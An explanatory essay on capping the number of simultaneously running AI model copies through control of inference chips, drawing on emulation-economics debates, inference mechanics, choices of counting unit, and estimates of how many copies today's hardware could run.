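# Limiting how many copies of an AI model run at once by controlling inference compute

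## Copy limits for emulated minds and their counterpart in AI

A modern AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation in which software adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. Using the finished model requires a separate computation called inference, in which a computer loads the weights into memory and generates a reply to a request. Developers train each version of a model once, and inference then runs every time somebody uses it.

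Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running them costs money because inference uses specialised chips and electricity for as long as the work continues. A running copy is one separate stream of work by a model, with its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and earlier steps relevant to its task. A company can run a million copies from a single file if it has enough chips, but it can't run any without them. Whoever controls the chips might therefore be able to limit how many copies run at once. A binding limit of this kind is a copy cap. Few people have proposed one for AI, but writers on emulated minds have been arguing about something close to it since the 1990s.

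That technology is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Early writers called emulations "uploads". Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the basic idea as scanning one brain's structure in detail and building software that behaves in essentially the same way. The economist Robin Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, lists three requirements: fast parallel computers, a scan at fine spatial and chemical resolution, and good models of how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. The builders would not need to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) covers five organisms, from a worm with about 300 neurons to the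 human, with 86 billion.

### Hanson's wage argument

Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen to work and wages if emulation arrived before any other form of human-level AI. A new human worker takes about two decades to raise and train, whereas a copy of an emulation has all the original's skills and can work immediately. The number of emulations could therefore grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, provided someone paid for the hardware.

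Hanson gives the example of an emulated contract lawyer who is offered funding for a copy of herself. She has no strong feelings about having a near-twin, and the copy would start with none of her possessions. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. The copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its wages, as long as enough is left for the copy to live on. Many emulations might refuse such an offer, but Hanson argues that a few willing ones are enough to bring the wage for contract lawyers down to roughly the lowest amount that any one capable emulation will accept. Unless the willing ones can agree among themselves to hold back, each can be copied again and again for as long as the wage stays above the minimum. Many of the original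 lawyers lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has gone up.

As an invented example, suppose that hardware for one emulation costs $1 an hour and that a million human lawyers earn $50 an hour each. Suppose also that clients spend a fixed $50 million an hour on legal work, so doubling the number of lawyers halves the wage.

| Lawyers at work | Hourly wage | Wage minus hardware cost |
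|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | $49 |
| 2 million | $25 | $24 |
| 10 million | $5 | $4 |
| 50 million | $1 | $0 |

The first copy earns $50 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run. When there are two million lawyers, each further copy still earns $24 an hour more than it costs, and anyone who declines to make one leaves that profit to a competitor. Copying stops only at 50 million lawyers, when the wage has fallen to the $1 an hour that the hardware costs. Human lawyers will have left the profession long before then, since they cannot live on that wage.

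In the 1994 essay, copying stops when wages fall to the lowest income an emulation will accept, which could be higher than the cost of hardware. If hardware cost $1 an hour and the least demanding lawyer insisted on $2 more, copying would stop at a wage of $3. But Hanson expected competition to reduce this margin, because emulations who accept less get copied more and investors would seek them out as the most likely to repay their loans. He later gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for a job falls to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training one emulation for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. With millions of copies, the training cost per copy is close to zero.

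Hardware prices can also change. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes copying as continuing until the rising price of computing equals the falling wage. In the invented example, if factories had built machines for only ten million emulated lawyers, the owners could rent them out for $5 an hour instead of $1. Wage and rent would both be $5, and ten million lawyers would be running, however many copies of the file existed.

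### Why limit copies, and why look to hardware

If unlimited copying pushes wages down to the cost of a machine, the obvious remedy is to limit copying. Hanson and Hughes (2007) discussed this in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hanson said that paying emulations far more than they cost to create would mean stopping the vast majority of them from ever existing. James Hughes, a bioethicist who had attacked Hanson's 1994 essay, replied that reproductive control on emulations "would make perfect sense". He argued that people who do not yet exist have no rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson disagreed because he thinks it is good to create lives worth living. He therefore counted preventing them as a real drawback of any such policy, though not necessarily a decisive one.

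Redistribution alone would not solve the problem either. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) pointed out that a welfare programme that guaranteed every emulation a minimum income without limiting reproduction would go bankrupt very quickly. He thought a population of emulations might double in days or less. He noted that even settling space in every direction at the speed of light would not keep up, because reachable resources would grow only with the square of elapsed time, while the population could grow exponentially.

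A copy limit could apply to the emulation's file or to the machines that run it. The file looks hard to control. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an emulation, millions of illicit copies could end up doing forced labour in hidden places. Shulman expected a greater incentive for piracy than exists for any program today, because emulated labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than software does. He also saw great practical difficulties in relying on patents and copyright. But a pirate with a stolen file would still need another machine for each additional worker, and machines have to be manufactured and powered and cannot be copied like files.

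The case for rationing hardware is an inference from the premises of Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom, none of whom drew up such a scheme. It holds only while the machines are scarce and easy to find. Hanson, however, imagined nanomechanical computers so compact that an emulation running about 260 times faster than a person would fit inside a body 7 millimetres tall and draw 16 watts, with billions of emulations in one high-rise. An inspector would have little hope of counting such machines. The large, power-hungry chips that run today's AI are easier to find and count.

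### What the emulation writers said about restraint

From the start, Hanson opposed bans on emulation or copying. He expected voters to demand them, but thought that without a world government or strong international agreements they would only delay matters until some country went ahead. Even under a world government, people might copy in secret and hide it with cryptography. He argued that delay would also do harm, because computers would keep getting cheaper and the eventual transition would be more sudden. A few early emulations could then fill most of the available jobs before anyone else had a chance. If politicians had to act, he preferred a tax on emulations and copies, with the proceeds going to the people who lost out, though he called especially heavy taxes unwise.

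Hanson's most concrete account of enforcement comes from his debate with Hughes. He supposed that running an emulation costs $1 a year and that the law has raised the wage to $100 a year. John Smith, an emulation, wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year, while running 10,000 copies of himself illegally would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and none of the copies would be likely to complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an emulation reasonably efficiently. Alternatively, officials would need accurate estimates of how much labour each product requires, to spot firms that declared too few workers. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", which would take global governance. Hughes agreed with that last step.

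Inspecting every capable computer is the closest any of these texts comes to capping copies through hardware, and Hanson raised it as a reason to doubt copy limits. He argued that a tighter restriction raises the reward for breaking it, so enforcement has to become more intrusive. In the lawyers' example, a cap of two million would leave $24 an hour for anyone who could run one more copy undetected. Hanson guessed that regulation could not hold wages above about ten times their unregulated level, but he gave no derivation, so the figure is best read as an illustration. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he again argued that a black market would spread without harsh worldwide enforcement, and that modest enforcement could sustain only modest restrictions.

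Hughes answered that better technology makes both evasion and enforcement cheaper. Catching every speeding driver in Connecticut would take ten times as many police officers, he said, but a tracker in each car could do it at little cost, and voters could then decide whether they wanted the law enforced. He also suggested requiring every emulation to spend at least 30% of its processor cycles on its own enrichment instead of paid work. If hardware cost $1 an hour, this rule would raise the cost of an hour of paid work to about $1.43. It would affect the number of emulations much less than the way they live.

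Restraint could also come from the copies themselves. Hanson thought some families of copies might centralise the decision about how many to make, to keep their prices up. Shulman developed a stronger version of this idea based on superorganisms, which he defined as groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An improved emulation that copied itself without limit would quickly drive its own wage down to subsistence and earn little from the improvement. A superorganism could hold its numbers down, as a monopolist restricts output, and spend the profit on further research, with no need for courts.

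In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same coordination at low cost. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end its life when it could no longer pay to live. The rent on hardware would then limit the population without an authority having to set a cap.

Shulman and Bostrom both thought that a limit in one country would not last. Shulman argued that if the economy doubled every few weeks, a country that restricted its emulations could fall behind its rivals in wealth and military power almost at once, and might drop its rules to avoid that. He allowed an exception for a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, and described how superorganisms might build one. Rival states would form joint inspection teams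 with copies from each side, and would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could not carry secrets home. Emulated police could be numerous enough to watch every resident, and he listed regulations on how emulations reproduce among the rules they could enforce. He added that the same police could maintain a permanent totalitarian state.

Bostrom did not design a copy limit for emulations, but he warned that without social limits on reproduction, average income would fall until frequent copying became unaffordable. The ban and the tax he considered apply to "outsourcing" rather than copying. In outsourcing, emulations hand over more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules until nothing recognisably human, or even conscious, may be left. He judged a ban crude and costly, and preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidise minds with lives worth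 valuing. More broadly, he proposed that society shape the conditions under which different kinds of mind multiply, explicitly including the duplication of emulations, and a copy limit would fit within that proposal. He held that only a singleton could make such a policy last, and conceded that a singleton might turn out to be oppressive and permanent.

### Who controls computing time

A limit on hardware depends on computer owners being able to decide what runs on their machines. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) treated this as central to the safety of emulation as a whole. They concluded that emulation looks comparatively safe if property rights in processor cycles (computing time) are essentially enforceable, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

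Their concern was computer security in general, not a cap on copies, but it applies directly to a cap. Even if a regulator correctly counted every machine in a country and licensed its owner, the limit would fail if intruders could run extra, uncounted copies on other people's machines.

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Hanson had given a similar reason for not delaying it. In both accounts, scarce computing power slows the growth of the emulated population, but this limit weakens as computers improve. Eckersley and Sandberg also argued that open research makes emulation safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they cannot.

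### The parallel with AI

Once a developer has paid to train an AI model, it can copy the model freely, and this ease of copying is what made emulations seem so disruptive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares a brain scan, which records which neurons connect and how strongly, to the weights of an artificial neural network. The economic argument never depended on brains, however. *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (Shulman 2010), written for a seminar at Oxford in January 2010, stated the premise in terms of any intelligent software that could replace human labour and be cheaply copied.

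Economists now discuss the same prospect for AI. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains how this could happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the work people do. If the supply of such workers grows much faster than the supply of everything else they need, such as railways, each additional worker adds less to output and wages fall. The argument holds only if AI hardware is easier to expand than other kinds of capital. It is unclear whether a copy cap would stop human wages from falling, since prices and ownership would change too.

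The parallel is not exact. Hanson's lawyer could refuse to be copied, and her minimum income set a lower limit on the wage. The company that runs an AI model decides how many copies to start and pays them nothing, so the price of their work can fall to the cost of inference. It is also less clear what counts as one copy of an AI model, because one set of weights in a machine's memory can serve many streams of work at once, whereas an emulation is a single mind with a continuous life.

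Chips nevertheless limit the number of running copies today. A developer can easily duplicate its weights, but this doesn't by itself get more work done. Each stream of work needs a share of a chip's memory and processing time, and when all the chips are busy, new requests have to wait or existing ones slow down. The same is true for anyone who steals or legally downloads the weights. At present this limit depends on how many chips manufacturers can make and customers will pay for, and it rises with every new data centre.

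## What counts as one running copy of an AI model

A legal limit on copies has to specify what is counted. The five candidates are loaded models (sets of weights held in a machine's memory), running copies, tokens per second, active chips, and human-equivalent workers. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. In practice, hundreds of copies share a machine, so an operator can change one of these numbers a great deal without changing the others. Most of them would rise and fall together if every running copy had its own machine.

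### How one loaded model serves many streams

A server handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decoding, the model writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

The server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. For each token, the model calculates pairs of number lists called keys and values. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares a key to an index entry that shows what kind of information is present, and a value to the information itself. When the model works on a later token, it searches the stored keys for relevant earlier passages and uses the matching values. This store, called the KV cache, grows quickly. After only 100 tokens, Llama 3 70B, a model at least 20 times smaller than the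 leading ones, has 64,000 key-value pairs to draw on.

Each stream has its own KV cache because each has its own text, but all the streams use the same weights. The chips must read the weights from memory to write a token, and a single reading can serve one stream or hundreds. Servers therefore group requests into batches and write the next token for every stream in the batch at once. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) notes that larger batches generally raise total output, but every added request takes up memory for its cache, and replies can slow down.

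### The trade between number and speed

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example of how far the number of running copies can be traded against their speed. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). The weights take up 500 of the rack's 13,400 gigabytes of memory. Each request has an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token reply. The cache for each prompt takes about 0.28 gigabytes.

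Two things take time. The first is moving data. Reading the weights once for each of the 1,000 reply tokens takes about 869 milliseconds in total, however many streams are in the batch, and reading the caches adds about half a millisecond per stream. The second is calculation, which takes about 1.5 milliseconds per stream for the prompt and reply together. The rack can do both at once, by calculating on new prompts while it moves data for replies already under way, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For a batch of B streams:

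time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5 × B) and (1.5 × B)

In a small batch, moving data takes longer than computing, so an extra stream adds very little to the total time. The two times become equal at about 870 streams. Beyond that, each extra stream adds 1.5 milliseconds, so every stream slows down and total output stops rising. The figures below are calculated from the formula.

| Streams running | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack |
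|---|---|---|
| 350 | 960 | 335,000 |
| 870 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 8,700 | 77 | 667,000 |
| 19,000 | 35 | 667,000 |

The last row uses the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept. Between 870 and 19,000 streams, the rack does the same amount of work.

Suppose a regulator finds 8,700 copies running on this rack and orders the operator to cut them to 870. The remaining copies would each run ten times as fast, so the rack would produce as many tokens as before. To halve the output by limiting copies, the regulator would have to allow only about 350, or 4% of the original number.

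The turning point also depends on prompt length. With 25,000-token prompts, it falls to about 130 streams, because the computation needed for each request grows faster than the prompt does. A limit of 870 copies per rack would therefore not reduce the operator's output at either length.

These figures come from a simplified model, and real racks do worse. Epoch AI compared a fuller version of the model with 111 benchmark runs and lowered its estimate for the rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Fixed delays at each step raise the turning point, while speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, lowers it. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark built from recorded coding sessions, also shows the trade-off on real hardware by varying how many sessions a server handles at once.

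Fewer, faster copies can't always replace many slow ones. A coding agent that writes faster still has to wait ten minutes for a ten-minute test to finish. But when copies spend most of their time reading and writing text, a limit on their number mainly changes how the operator divides up the work.

### Five units and who could count them

An operator can easily count its loaded models and rearrange them. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) describes 72 chips arranged as six loaded models, three on eight chips each for reading prompts and three on 16 chips each for writing replies. Another operator could spread one loaded model over the same chips. Some models don't fit on one machine. Quilici and colleagues report that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too big for a single server of Nvidia B200 chips. An inspector would need the operator's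 configuration records to know how many loaded models a building held. Limiting the number of loaded models would also do little, because an operator can comply by running fewer of them with bigger batches.

Running copies are the closest match to what the emulation writers had in mind. The software that schedules requests must track every stream it is serving, so a company could report the number at any moment, though outsiders would have to trust the report. Published limits on customers use other units. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty ways to govern inference, lists the limits that OpenAI sets for each customer, which cover requests and tokens per minute and per day, among other things, but not the number of streams open at once.

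Tokens per second measure how fast a model reads and writes text. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already record tokens for every request because they bill by the token. Their records separate fresh prompt text from text already in the cache, and Anthropic and OpenAI also report hidden reasoning separately. A regulator would have to decide which of these to count. The choice matters most for agents, which send their whole history back to the server at every step. In the coding sessions behind AgentX, the server could take more than 95% of the prompt from its cache.

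The amount of text in a token also varies, because each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of material. The number of characters per token differed between tokenizers by about 20 to 50% on most kinds, and by 100% on digits and emojis. The usual rule that a token is about three quarters of an English word is only approximate. The DeepSeek and Mistral tokenizers average closer to 0.6 words per token for the 10,000 most common English words, while those of Claude and Gemini stay well above 0.75 for the 5,000 most common.

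The amount of text in a token can also change when a developer updates a model. Anthropic warned customers that Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same input into up to 1.35 times as many tokens as the previous version. Under a fixed token limit, that update could cut the permitted amount of text by about a quarter. A developer could get around a limit by training a model with longer tokens.

Active chips are the only one of the five that an inspector could count without relying on the company's software records, at least in a large data centre. But the amount of work done per chip keeps changing. A rack of 72 GB300 chips can do 50% more calculations per second than a rack of 72 GB200s, according to specifications listed by Epoch AI. A law could correct for this by counting in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Software changes would be harder to correct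 for. Quilici and colleagues describe one scheduling change that raised output by 141% on the same hardware, although the typical wait for the first token grew from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

The human-equivalent worker is the most useful unit for anyone worried about wages, and the hardest to measure. It is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. This can't be measured directly, so someone has to choose the tasks, find out how long people take to do them, and measure how many tokens the model needs for the same result. If a day's work takes a million tokens and an improved model needs only half a million, the number of human-equivalent workers doubles with no change in chips, streams or tokens per second.

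Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, takes on the related problem of counting AI systems that might deserve moral consideration. He makes one estimate from the uses people may find for such systems and another from the supply and efficiency of chips. He describes the inputs to both as speculative, and a legal limit on running copies would need a firmer basis for counting.

### Hard cases

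Coding agents now routinely start sub-agents, which are new streams that do part of a job and report back. In the AgentX dataset, 175 of the 393 sessions used sub-agents. These sessions started 1,697 in total, half of which finished within 2.27 minutes. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the law is dealing with one agent or eighteen. Because they are interested in liability, their answer depends on whether the copies pursue the same goals. A compute limit can use a cruder test, which counts each stream with its own context and KV cache as one running copy. By that test, the assistant and its seventeen sub-agents are eighteen running copies while they are all working.

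However, that count would rise and fall within minutes. An operator near its limit could also have the main agent do the seventeen jobs one after another, which would use about the same number of tokens but take longer. Arbel and colleagues avoid counting copies for liability purposes by proposing a registered legal entity, owned by people and run by AI systems, that would be legally responsible for everything done in its name. A regulator could similarly give each registered entity a share of computing capacity, regardless of how many agents use it.

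Idle sessions also make running copies hard to count. An agent alternates between writing text and waiting for a tool or a person. The median gap between turns in the AgentX data is 3.84 seconds, and about a tenth of the gaps last longer than a minute. A waiting session uses no compute, but its cache still occupies memory. A server short of space can move the cache to cheaper memory, or delete it and rebuild it from the text if the session resumes. A session saved only as text is not a running copy, just as a file of weights on a disk is not. Counting open sessions would therefore include many that are idle, while counting only the sessions writing text at one instant would miss agents that are between steps.

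Counting tokens avoids the problem of idle time, because a waiting session adds nothing to the total. It also works better than a headcount for comparing one long chain of reasoning with many short ones. A model might write 100,000 tokens of reasoning in a single stream, or the operator might run 100 streams that write 1,000 tokens each and keep the best answer. Ansari notes that developers use both methods to get better results from a finished model. The second method has 100 times the headcount, but both produce the same number of tokens. At 770 tokens a second for each stream, the long chain takes over two minutes and the short ones, run at the same time, take little more than a second. The amount of computing isn't identical, because the long chain has to read from a growing cache and the short ones may each have to process the prompt. Even so, a strict limit on copies would favour the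 long chain, whether or not it solved the problem better.

Smaller models complicate almost every unit. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one to do much of the same work at lower cost. If the small model needs a quarter of the computing per token, a limit on chips allows roughly four times as much text. A limit on tokens holds output steady, but it could be too strict if the small model is worse and needs more attempts. Epoch AI expects smaller, cheaper models to keep catching up quickly with today's best, so a regulator would face this problem continually.

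A distilled or slightly retrained model has different weights from the original, so a rule about "copies of model X" would not cover it. A workable cap would have to apply to every model above some level of ability or size, which adds a second quantity to define and measure.

### Why emulations are easier to count

A brain emulation would have a more natural unit than an AI model. Its computer has to update the simulated brain at every step of simulated time, whatever the person is thinking about, so each simulated second of thought needs roughly the same amount of computation. Hardware that supports 1,000 emulations at human speed could instead support 100 at ten times human speed, so a limit on the number of emulations would have the same loophole as a limit on the number of AI copies. A regulator could close it by counting simulated hours of thought instead of emulations.

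The hardware time needed for a token, by contrast, varies with the model, the length of the context and the number of other streams in the batch. In the Epoch AI example, a token takes twice as much of the rack's time in a batch of 350 streams as in a batch of 870. Emulations would also gain much less from batching. Each would learn from its own experience, which changes the connections in the simulated brain, so even two copies of one person would soon need separate files in memory. Today's AI models normally keep the same weights while they work, and only the context differs between streams.

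AI copies also lack the continuous life of an emulation. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that simultaneous instances of an AI model have no access to each other's memories. Instances don't stay in one place either. Beckmann and Butlin repeat an example from the philosopher David Chalmers in which a server in New York handles one step of a conversation, a server in Texas handles the next, and one in California handles the third. A single chip may be working on many conversations at the same time.

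For that reason, Beckmann and Butlin doubt that a piece of hardware could be the individual, if a language model has a mind at all. One of their three strongest candidates is the virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines it runs on. This is close to a running copy. Another philosopher, Jonathan Birch, objects that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this connection is too weak for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored keys and values carry far richer information forward. However, a server can delete these and rebuild them from the transcript and the weights, which weakens their reply.

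Chip clusters mix together the calculations for many chats. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) argues that if those calculations could produce consciousness, one could coherently count many minds in the cluster or at most one, and it isn't clear how to decide between these counts. Regulators could avoid having to choose by limiting streams, tokens or chips instead of the number of AI minds.

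### Choosing a unit

For a company that serves models and keeps honest records, tokens per second are a better basis for a cap than running copies. The company already collects the data, idle sessions don't count toward the cap, and the company can't get around it by running fewer copies faster. The regulator would still need separate allowances for different models, or a way to weight their tokens.

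One way to count running copies is to weight each token by the computation used to produce it. Kimi K2.6 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token, with one multiplication and one addition for each, so a token takes about 64 billion operations, plus those needed to process the context. A model that used half as many parameters per token would get almost twice the token allowance on short texts. That is reasonable if its tokens are worth about half as much, but too generous if it is a distilled model that does the job equally well. The token weights would need regular revision, based on tests of what each model can do.

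A regulator that can't rely on company records has to limit chips instead of copies. A chip limit caps total output for a given model, context length and standard of software, but the owner still chooses how many copies to run. The rack in the example could run 870 fast copies or 19,000 slow ones. If the concern is the number of separate agents, perhaps because people have to supervise each one, the regulator would also need a limit on that number, and the company's scheduling records to enforce it.

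## How many copies existing chips can run

The number of running copies that a stock of chips can support depends on how fast the chips calculate, how much calculation the model needs for one token, and how quickly each copy writes:

copies = usable operations per second ÷ (operations per token × tokens per second per copy)

An operation is a single multiplication or addition. The formula includes the word "usable" because chips that serve a model rarely reach their rated speed. It leaves out the effects of context length and batch size described above.

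### An early estimate for GPT-4

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's size or the number of chips it owned, so Davidson worked backwards from the training run. He assumed that training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, which would mean the chips averaged about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. OpenAI could use the same chips to run the model once training ended.

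He estimated the computation needed per token from the "Chinchilla" rule, which holds that developers get the most from a given amount of training compute by using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (each number in the weights). Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for every token. Training a model with N parameters therefore takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A total of 3 × 10²⁵ operations implies 500 billion parameters. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so each token takes 10¹² operations. The chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each.

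Davidson chose ten tokens a second as a generous allowance for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later used 100 tokens a minute for a person's inner monologue. At that rate the same chips would support 1.8 million copies, though the copies together would do no more work than before.

The estimate could be too high or too low for other reasons. Chips usually compute less efficiently when generating text than when training a model, which would lower the number of copies. But if GPT-4 used only some of its parameters for each token, as was widely reported, each token took less compute than Davidson assumed and the number should be higher.

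By the same method, Davidson expected the number of copies to grow with each generation of models. Training on a token takes six operations per parameter and writing one takes two, so in the time a training run lasts, the same chips can write three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever its size. Davidson supposed that GPT-5 would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and ten times as much training text. Training it in the same time would take 100 times the computing power, but writing each token would take only ten times as much computation. OpenAI could then run 3 million copies, and 30 million after another tenfold increase in both parameters and training text.

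Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Even at the low end of that speed range, the copies could do roughly as much work as tens of millions of people.

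### When each task needs more computing

These forecasts assume that a model needs about as many tokens as a person would for the same work. The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this assumption in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He noted that if a model needs 100 times more inference per task, for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Davidson's 300,000 copies would become 3,000. Ord concluded that the first human-level systems might have less impact than people expected.

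In this argument, a "copy" is a worker that finishes tasks at a given pace. If the model uses the extra inference for one chain of reasoning 100 times longer, the chips can still run about as many streams, but each stream takes 100 times as long to finish. If the model makes 100 attempts in parallel, each worker uses 100 streams. In both cases, the chips complete a hundredth as many tasks.

Ord's argument applies best to tasks at the limit of a model's ability. Easier tasks need far less reasoning, and developers have quickly cut the cost of matching earlier top results. Expensive inference may therefore keep the first human-level AI workers scarce only temporarily.

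### How many workers OpenAI could deploy

Researchers can account for Ord's point in an estimate by measuring how many tokens a model needs to do a person's work. Epoch AI tried this for GPT-5 in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025).

It first estimated how many tokens OpenAI produced each day, in two ways. Using press reports, it put OpenAI's total computing power at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, with 480,000 of them running models. If the chips reached 5 to 30% of their rated speed, they could perform around 10²⁵ operations a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 and 300 billion parameters per token, which takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

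The other method started from ChatGPT's usage, which was probably about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens. Epoch AI added a quarter to cover businesses that use the model through their own software, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reported a similar volume, equivalent to about 35 trillion tokens a day across its models. Because one of the two methods is based on usage, the combined estimate is closer to OpenAI's normal output at the time than to the most its chips could have produced.

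Epoch AI then converted tokens into working days in two ways. The first was based on how fast people think, around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second was based on completed work and used software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long skilled people take to do tasks and tests whether AI models can do them. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

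| Basis for one working day | Tokens per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| Software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

The last row shows Ord's effect in practice. GPT-5 uses 33 times as many tokens as a person's thoughts would fill, so the chips can run 1/33 as many workers.

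Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Much of the uncertainty arises because the number of tokens a model needs varies so much between tasks. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thoughts would take up, but it may need many more to debug a program.

The estimate covers only work that GPT-5 could do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees. The world's working population is about a hundred times larger than that. But Epoch AI noted that the leading AI developers together employed only around 10,000 people. If a developer assigned even a small part of an AI workforce of 7 million to AI research, and the models were good enough at it, the AI workers would far outnumber the human researchers.

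OpenAI's capacity has grown since then. Epoch AI found that the company's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A simple projection puts the median at about 28 million by October 2026, assuming that this rate continued, later models needed as much computing per task as GPT-5, and the share of chips used for inference stayed the same.

### Why counting by brains gives a smaller number

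Earlier writers often divided a stock of computing power by the amount they thought a human brain uses. Using the common figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers. It described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the difference is a factor of 70.

The gap comes mostly from the number of operations each token of thought takes. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute is thinking at about 8.4 tokens a second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, each token takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations. Epoch AI's totals for GPT-5 imply roughly 5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, about 225 times fewer.

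GPT-5 loses some of that advantage by using more tokens. In a workforce of 7 million, each worker would use about 2.7 million tokens per working day, 11 times as many as a person's thoughts would fill. That reduces the advantage to a factor of about 20. The brain method also gives each worker enough computing for 24 hours, while the other method assumes an eight-hour day. This difference triples the gap, to about 60. Rounding the brain-based count down to 100,000 accounts for the rest of the gap.

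Besides thinking in words, a brain processes sight and sound, controls the body and keeps learning, and nobody knows how many operations any of this takes. In a 2020 study for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, though he did not claim to have measured what the brain does.

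For AI models, the token-based estimate is more useful because it starts from work that a model has done. The brain-based estimate is closer to what a whole brain emulation would need, but it may still be too low, because reproducing the workings of a particular brain could take much more computing than matching its performance. Chips that run millions of AI workers might therefore support fewer than 100,000 emulations at human speed.

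### World totals

Much of the world's AI computing power lies outside OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 what all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they ran Kimi K2.6. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these Blackwell-generation chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

The estimate scales up the model of a single rack described earlier, including its allowance for real-world inefficiency. Prompts of 8,000 tokens represent general use, while prompts of 25,000 and 128,000 tokens represent coding agents with moderate and long histories. Each reply is 1,000 tokens. Epoch AI did not publish the numbers of streams in the last column, which come from dividing the totals by the same minimum speed as before, 35 tokens a second. Several leading models were running at close to that speed at the time.

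| Tokens in each prompt | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Streams at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | about 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | about 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | about 14 million |

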